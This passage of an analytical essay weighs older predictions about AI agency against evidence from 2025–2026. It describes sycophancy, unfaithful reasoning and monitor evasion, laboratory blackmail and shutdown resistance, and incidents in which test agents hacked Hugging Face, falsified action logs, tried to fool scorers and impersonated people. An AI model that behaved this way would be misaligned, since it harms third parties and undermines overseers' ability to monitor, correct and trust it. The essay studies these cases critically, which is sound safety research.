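Most people still used agents for very short stretches. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026. By contrast, as Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had claimed by late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a complete messaging app. Anthropic's interpretation is that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. The gap between this claim and ordinary use might equally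 reflect sensible caution, or jobs that do not take long.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code on several plans so that it no longer asks users to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks off. In October the company announced it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

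A 97 percent approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that making people click "OK" every few steps does not keep a system safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the automated check before relying on it.

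### The predictions and the record

In 2023 a participant in an online discussion of Karnofsky's essay judged both sides fairly wrong. They wrote that AI had become far more general than the tool camp had expected, but that the models were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised them because they had expected such general ability to require agency. Another participant thought AI was heading towards agents by default. They said they would consider themselves very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete in five years, unless people had coordinated to hold agents back.

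In less than three years, agents began doing useful work for hours at a time, so the 2023 verdict, though reasonable then, is clearly out of date as a description of what models can do. The verdict can also mean that models had no drive of their own, since they answered a prompt and then stopped. A longer time horizon does not refute that reading, because an agent can work for 12 hours on a task that someone gave it and then stop. Whether agents ever pursue goals that nobody gave them is a separate question with its own evidence.

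The record counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tool mode would be the default. Many people still use AI to answer questions, but developers now train their leading models to act, and they sell products built around that ability. Hobbyists also disproved his claim that adding a master loop would not be tempting when, in 2023, they ran such loops around a model that failed half the time on tasks of a few minutes. They can hardly have been very confident that this was safe, but they were usually risking little more than their own time and files. The low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data also suggests that many people still take more care when a mistake would be serious.

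Karnofsky doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, because he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the world. Developers avoided this need by first training models on text to give them broad knowledge, then applying trial and error to tasks that a computer could score. His doubt still partly applies, since the gains are smallest on tasks that a computer can't score.

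Yudkowsky was right that people would let software act without approving every step when human advice took too much time or added too little. But he had also argued in 2008 that even a question-answering machine needs goals to decide how to think, and the chatbots of 2023 could answer questions on almost any subject without the deliberate search over plans that he and Karnofsky were debating. His Rubik's Cube argument, that a machine would solve hard problems by writing its own programs, was more accurate. Coding agents now routinely write a program, run it and read the result when a problem is too large to work through step by step.

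## Whether AI advice is honest and checkable

Karnofsky trusted a tool's advice because the tool would gain nothing by misleading anyone and people could inspect how it reached its answer. Yudkowsky replied that users would have to trust the hardest answers without being able to check them. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots for advice, so researchers can measure how often the answers are slanted, how much the written reasoning reveals, and how well readers notice problems.

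### Why training on approval produces flattery

In Karnofsky's pseudocode, the score depended on the route and not on how the driver felt about the map. In the reinforcement learning that shapes chatbots, the score combines several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct or safe and others for whether people like it. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so training on approval can teach a model to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy.

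Imagine a user who asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer earns 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while an agreeable one earns 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the scores are:

```
frank answer     = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w
agreeable answer = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w
```

The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. It scores 0.81 against 0.76 when w is 0.3, and 0.75 against 0.80 when w is 0.5. The developer in this example never asked for flattery, but gave too much weight to a signal that is often useful.

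Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. This user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which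 the model had learned to seek. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's answers did differ from what OpenAI wanted, since its published guidelines discourage sycophancy. It is less clear that the model had goals, because a learned habit of agreeing would produce the same answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from flattery.

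The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

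In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25 percent more convinced they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering answers more and were more inclined to use the model again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not noticeably weaken its effect.

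The forum's verdicts are only one standard of good behaviour. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so the 49 percent figure may not describe the chatbots of late 2026. The preference for flattery is a more lasting problem, because a company that measures success by ratings or repeat visits has a commercial reason to keep some flattery in its chatbot.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

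A reader could correct for flattery if the model's chain of thought showed what had influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they look for inconsistencies.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six types of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's data, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1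 in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation did not mean that a model had disclosed more.

Anthropic also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints more often, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Rewarding a correct final answer therefore did little to encourage them to explain where it came from.

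Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Depending on the model, 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the answers influenced by a hint acknowledged it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggested that the difference might come from his more explicit hints, changes to the model, or his looser judging standard. His two scoring methods gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent on the same answers. The rates therefore depend heavily on the method, but both studies found many explanations that left out an influence on the answer.

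Models were especially likely to leave social pressure unmentioned. They acknowledged only 35.5 percent of hints that they had given a certain answer before and 53.9 percent of hints attributed to an expert, compared with 79.4 percent of hints about unauthorised access. This is a problem for someone seeking advice, because the influences that models most often omit from their reasoning are similar to those that produce flattery.

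*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. It might say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but still weren't entirely faithful.

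By September 2026 OpenAI had found that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was also harder to monitor. OpenAI tests this by having a monitor review a model's chain of thought, its actions, or both, and measuring how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitors which saw both the reasoning and the actions also did significantly worse at most output lengths.

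OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail:

- When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitor noticing.
- In one test, the mere information that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could lead Astra to write a much shorter one.
- Astra could do far more than earlier models with no written reasoning at all. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggested that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold.
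- OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

Most of the evasion appeared when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade, so these tests measure its ability to evade more than its tendency to do so. On other tests, Astra misled users less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down also matters to ordinary readers. When a model needs its chain of thought to solve a problem, the text has to contain at least some of the real work, but when it can reach the answer without one, the text may be an explanation added to an answer it would have given anyway.

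### Error, flattery and deception

A bad answer from a chatbot may be an error, flattery, or deliberate deception. Two people with opposite opinions can partly separate error from flattery by asking the same question. If both get the same wrong answer, the model has probably made an error, but if it tells each of them they are right, it is probably flattering them. Deception is harder to establish, because a researcher would need evidence that the model had a better answer and gave a worse one to change what the reader believed or did.

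All chatbots make errors. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual mistake, and Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that chatbots flatter users is also strong, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update plausibly explains how training produced the flattery.

Young found a gap between what models wrote in their reasoning and what they told the user, which is the nearest thing to deception in purely advisory use. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young took this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which invites a short reply that doesn't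 mention what influenced it. Either way, people who read only the answer miss something they would want to know.

OpenAI also tested models without a search tool on questions that normally require a web search, and counted how often the final message did not disclose that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. Leaving this out misleads the reader about how the model got its answer, but a habit of producing answers that look complete would explain the omission as well as a plan to deceive would. Researchers have found clearer cases of deception in models that act as agents.

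The evidence from advisory use therefore shows chatbots making errors and flattering people, but not misleading them to advance an aim of their own. Karnofsky was right to doubt that a tool would have such an aim, but wrong to infer that its reports would therefore be honest, at least for systems trained on people's reactions, because flattery slants answers even when a system has no aim beyond answering. The lack of evidence for deception will become less reassuring if models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor.

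### How well people resist a persuasive answer

A chatbot's owner might have an aim even if the chatbot does not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been updated, tests how far an AI can shift people's views when someone instructs it to. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

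In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to finalists and semi-finalists of major international debating competitions, and the best could win £1,000.

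| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best survey workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

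The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not close the gap. Limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds to match the debaters' own pace, did close it. Without the limit, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

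In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded over time. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

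Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, so their results do not suggest that chatbots slant ordinary advice this much. They are better evidence of how well people notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. With 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, participants had roughly 23 seconds to consider each one. Karnofsky expected people to examine a tool's output before acting on it, but these participants were poor at spotting false claims as they read. But they had little reason to look anything up, and a doctor or an engineer checking advice in their own field would probably do better.

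### Which answers people can check

How much a reader has to trust an AI's answer depends on how hard the answer is to check, which varies enormously between subjects. In mathematics, some answers are very easy to check and others are very hard. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, some with proofs that a computer can check. A person or the model writes every step of such a proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to trust the model, or even understand the proof.

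A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, a theorem about every whole number that is both even and odd is trivially true, because there are no such numbers, and the proof-checking program would accept a proof of it. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so the program still spares people most of the checking. It also can't be flattered or persuaded. Proof checking is therefore a good answer to Yudkowsky's worry wherever people can state exactly what they want and a machine can test whether they got it.

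The manuscripts without formal proofs need to be checked by people. If a specialist took two weeks to check each of the 722, one person would need about 28 years to check them all. A mistake might be a single false step in a long, otherwise sound argument, and a confident style makes it easier to miss.

Medical advice is even harder to check, because even a careful expert may be unable to tell from the text whether it is right. Developers often measure its quality by grading answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. On one such test for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, Astra scored 68.2 out of 100. OpenAI lowered this to 64.7 to adjust for length, because longer answers have more chances to match points on the list. This grading can show that an answer resembles good advice, but it doesn't measure whether patients who follow the advice get better.

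To learn whether medical advice was good, someone has to try the treatment and compare the results with those of an alternative. If one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and another cures 50 percent, a trial needs nearly 400 people on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. One patient's recovery is therefore very little evidence about the advice. Strategic advice, such as whether a company should enter a new market, rarely allows such a test, because the company decides once and never sees what the alternative would have brought.

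People can still check parts of such an answer. A doctor can open a study that a chatbot cites and confirm within a few minutes that it reports the figure the chatbot gave. It is much harder to find out whether the chatbot left out studies that reached the opposite conclusion, because the doctor would have to repeat the search that the chatbot was meant to replace.

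## Whether AI agents pursue goals nobody gave them

The clearest cases of AI systems deceiving people come from agents, and researchers disagree about why it happens. An agent might deceive because the lie helps it finish its task, or because it has acquired an aim of its own. Developers can address the first cause by writing better tasks and rules, but an aim of the agent's own would be harder to remove because it could persist when the task changes.

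### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that without very careful design, even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines, take resources from other people and protect its goal from change.

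A chess robot can't play when it is off, so by its own standard being turned off is a very bad outcome. Suppose it plays ten games a day and could run for another year, but its owner plans to switch it off tonight. Resisting might save 3,650 games. If resistance has only a 1 percent chance of working and means giving up one game, the robot still gains 0.01 × 3,650 − 1 = 35.5 games on average. The same reasoning applies to a robot that sorts letters or folds shirts. A similar calculation favors acquiring money and computing power, which help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very smart people still disputed the point, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

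The calculation changes if the goal has an end, because a robot that only has to finish its current game gains nothing by running for another year. Omohundro therefore needed a reason to expect open-ended goals, or at least goals that an agent pursues consistently across everything it does, and he took one from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its money. He expected a self-modifying AI to remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single utility function. Today's agents do not rewrite themselves between tasks, so this pressure hardly applies to them yet. Even if it did, an agent's preferences could be consistent and still modest.

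Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system is already an agent, as Karnofsky objected in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so it cannot show that a tool would develop drives. The objection is correct, but it no longer applies to most of the systems that companies are building, because users give them a goal and the means to act on it. Omohundro's premise holds for these agents at least until they finish the task.

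### What would count as evidence

Suppose the patient's agent from the first section orders the drug and then keeps the password to the patient's bank account. The patient may have asked it to. If not, the agent might have left the password in a file by accident, as it might leave a receipt, although a password has far more uses. If the patient then clearly tells the agent to delete the password and it keeps a copy, a misunderstanding also becomes unlikely.

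Behaviour therefore deserves attention when nobody asked for it, when it would help with many different goals, and when it continues despite clear instructions. Even then, the agent might only be overeager, and might keep the password in case the pharmacy sends a second bill. To establish that the agent had its own aim, a researcher would want to see the behaviour continue after the order was complete, or the same aim appear in unrelated work.

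### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it much less common but did not stop it.

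Nobody had asked for blackmail, and staying in operation is useful for many goals, so the results fit Omohundro's argument. They may also reflect the design of the scenario. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options and placed a secret affair next to a deadline, and a model trained to continue text can predict blackmail from that setup. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or it may already have been reasoning more carefully in the runs where it noticed the contrivance.

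Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through a series of easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem, and the model had enough access to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

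Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This explains a good deal of the original result, but a few runs without resistance cannot rule out rare failures. A model that resisted 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

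Palisade then tested more models and more wordings. Some models still interfered with the shutdown when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and the rate reached 97 percent for one combination of model and wording. Clearer instructions generally lowered the rate, while wording that drew attention to the model's own survival raised it. The second effect counts against reading the test as a measure of a fixed desire to survive, because such a desire should not depend so much on whether the prompt mentions survival.

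*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism. It compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had collected striking anecdotes of apes making sentences, but when Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper argued that scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and used words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory of what they meant for a model.

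The criticism partly applies to the blackmail study, although that study had a control condition. A year later, AISI had to explain an incident of its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact the report.

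The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found a place where agents could leave messages and asked for help there. About 1,200 agents ended up using this message board. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

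Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. (Words such as "concluded" here describe what the agents wrote in their chains of thought.) They spent the next days looking for ways to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not set one up, so the flags would have passed anyway.

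They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. METR had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
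|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Under the instructions, an agent had to use the specified flaw and would fail if it used anything else. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering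 (manipulating people to get access). No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so.

METR also found that agents altered the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, entries showed one command while the computer ran another. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning behind them was about deceiving the automated scorer. Agents rarely planned to hide from people, and the plans they did make were weak.

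Some of the agents' behavior fits Omohundro's prediction about resources. They acquired login details and internet access because these might be useful later, often without a clear idea of how. Their behavior fits his prediction about self-protection much less well. Agents repeatedly ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent, which still had a large budget, wrote after pressure from the others, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag and expected a scorer to reject them anyway. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own success would not have sacrificed even a small chance of passing to help the others.

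Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, beginning with the AI company itself. She thought that by early 2027 agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler description, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task and finds that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all help. OpenAI took much the same view in August, when, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

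The two views are largely compatible, since an agent that takes over computers to pass a test has still taken them over. Cotra was mainly estimating what agents like these could do next, whereas the commenter was explaining why they acted as they did.

METR's account of motives has an unusual weakness because it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The three people working on it had far too much material to read themselves. In one case the model described a plainly deceptive act so charitably that METR called the analysis misleading. METR noticed no outright lies, but was not confident that it would have caught any.

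### The British institute's runs

Later the same month, AISI found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The exercise used simulated networks, but the agents could reach the internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise.

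| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

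The rates, 21 percent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the exercise. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to think that it could not succeed without going outside the intended limits. The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent did this even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need these instructions. It was also unsure when the agents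 understood that the people they were contacting were real.

So the deception meets the first two conditions for evidence of an unassigned goal but not the third, because nobody had clearly instructed against it. The Hugging Face case is stronger on the third condition because those agents had a clear rule about how to do the task, wrote that they were breaking it, and carried on.

### Findings from late 2026

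In November Anthropic published Siren, a test that measures how much clear rules affect Claude models' behavior. The models do routine tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with deliberately weak barriers and something useful outside. According to Anthropic's summary of more than 1,700 scenarios, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models looked outside, tried to get out or succeeded 21 to 32 percent of the time, but rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less.

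The article also reports rates of 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for the newest models, which are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's range unless they count different behaviour. One of the test's developers attributed much of the improvement to extra training. In both sets of figures, most of the boundary-crossing disappears once someone states the rules or trains the model to respect them, which suggests that the models were not strongly pursuing anything outside the boundary. Two percent is still a high rate for a widely used product, because if agents had such an opportunity in a million jobs, they would cross the boundary in up to 20,000.

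GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports another case, in which the testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up or stop. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation whose benchmark the problems supposedly came from. When Epoch's staff opened a channel for the agents to write to them, some posed as Epoch employees or auditors. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch had not independently confirmed. Agents that keep going after being told never to stop are following instructions, so the case provides little evidence about whether agents pursue goals of their own. It does show how far some agents will go when a careless user asks for unlimited persistence.

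OpenAI disclosed a stranger event on 18 November. After the text an agent was working from had been reset, the agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If the model had seen many such attacks in training, it may have reproduced one when it lost track of its task. This case is the hardest of these to explain as an agent trying too hard to complete its assigned task, but it is a single event and its cause is not settled.

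### Three readings

One reading of the record is that agents pursue assigned tasks too hard. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such incidents "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Reinforcement learning could explain this behavior, because it also strengthens cheating that nobody caught. Omohundro's 2008 talk described a similar problem, in which a chess robot with the goal of raising the number in its win counter would stop playing and change the number. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as winning real games, but developers who train on automatic scores are rewarding something much closer to the counter.

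Another reading is that agents imitate characters from their training text. Fiction contains many machines that fight to stay switched on and many cornered employees who turn to blackmail, and a model in a similar scene may continue it the way such stories usually go. The third reading, which worried Omohundro, is that training has given the model a lasting goal of its own, and the assigned task is just an opportunity to pursue it.

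A single incident can often fit all three, so researchers have to change the circumstances and see what happens to the behaviour.

| Change | Too much zeal for the task | Imitation | A lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task easy to complete honestly | Mostly stops | Continues if the story is the same | Continues when there is something to gain |
| Remove dramatic cues such as a threat or a secret | Little change | Mostly stops | Little change |
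| State the rules and their priority clearly | Falls, unless breaking them still seems to pay | Falls if the new wording suggests an obedient character | Falls where the agent expects to be caught |
| Move the model to an unrelated task | Stops | Stops unless the cues return | The same aim reappears by new means |

Excessive zeal explains most of the 2026 incidents best. The Hugging Face agents devoted enormous effort to a scorer, which matters only for passing a test, and the trouble began with tasks they could not complete honestly. The AISI runs in which an honest solution was available fit less well, although that solution may have been hard to find. Imitation seems most plausible in the blackmail study, given how much of the plot the researchers supplied. Palisade's finding that talk of survival increased resistance also suggests imitation.

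Neither reading easily explains why some agents gave up their own runs for others, since a narrow desire to pass one's own test would not produce this. The agents wrote about "the collective", "sacrifice" and "permadeath", a word from video games, which could be imitation. They may also have carried a useful habit from training into a setting where nobody wanted it, as an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not have the scope to find out.

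Of the possible explanations, a lasting goal has the least direct support, though the line between a goal and a habit is not sharp. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the tendency predates the July tests. A habit recurs in similar situations, whereas an agent with a goal would act more flexibly, perhaps collecting passwords in one job and flattering a manager in another because both served the same end. The difference may not matter to someone whose systems an agent has broken into, but it matters a great deal to a developer. The developer can train away a habit by finding the situations that trigger it, but would have to worry that a model with a goal was only waiting for a better opportunity.

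### What nobody has reported

As of December 2026, no public report describes an agent that kept one aim across unrelated deployments, or one that gathered money or access while working for one customer and saved it for its own purpose while working for another. In the nearest cases, agents left notes for later agents. The first agent on the Hugging Face message board left a file of its findings for a successor with more time, and an agent in AISI's exercise left accounts for those that came after it. In both cases, the later agents had to pass the same test, so the notes can be explained as help with a shared task, without assuming a separate purpose.

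AISI likewise found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is somewhat reassuring because people use agents far more in ordinary work than in tests. A strong and common drive of the kind Omohundro described should have surfaced there by now, though a weak or rare one might not have. Most agents start each job without any memory of the last, so a lasting aim would have to come from the model's training or from something the agent left where a later copy could find it. The reasoning that might reveal such an aim is also becoming harder to monitor. A proper search would require comparing what copies of the same model did for many different customers, and for the leading models only the companies that host them have those records.

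## Yudkowsky's argument for a rapid intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky's older argument was about how quickly an AI's abilities might grow once it could improve itself, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents did damage with abilities they already had. In December 2008, near the end of his debate with Hanson, he defined foom as a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "local" meant that one AI or one project would make the gains while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. The AI would become far smarter than anything else and could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

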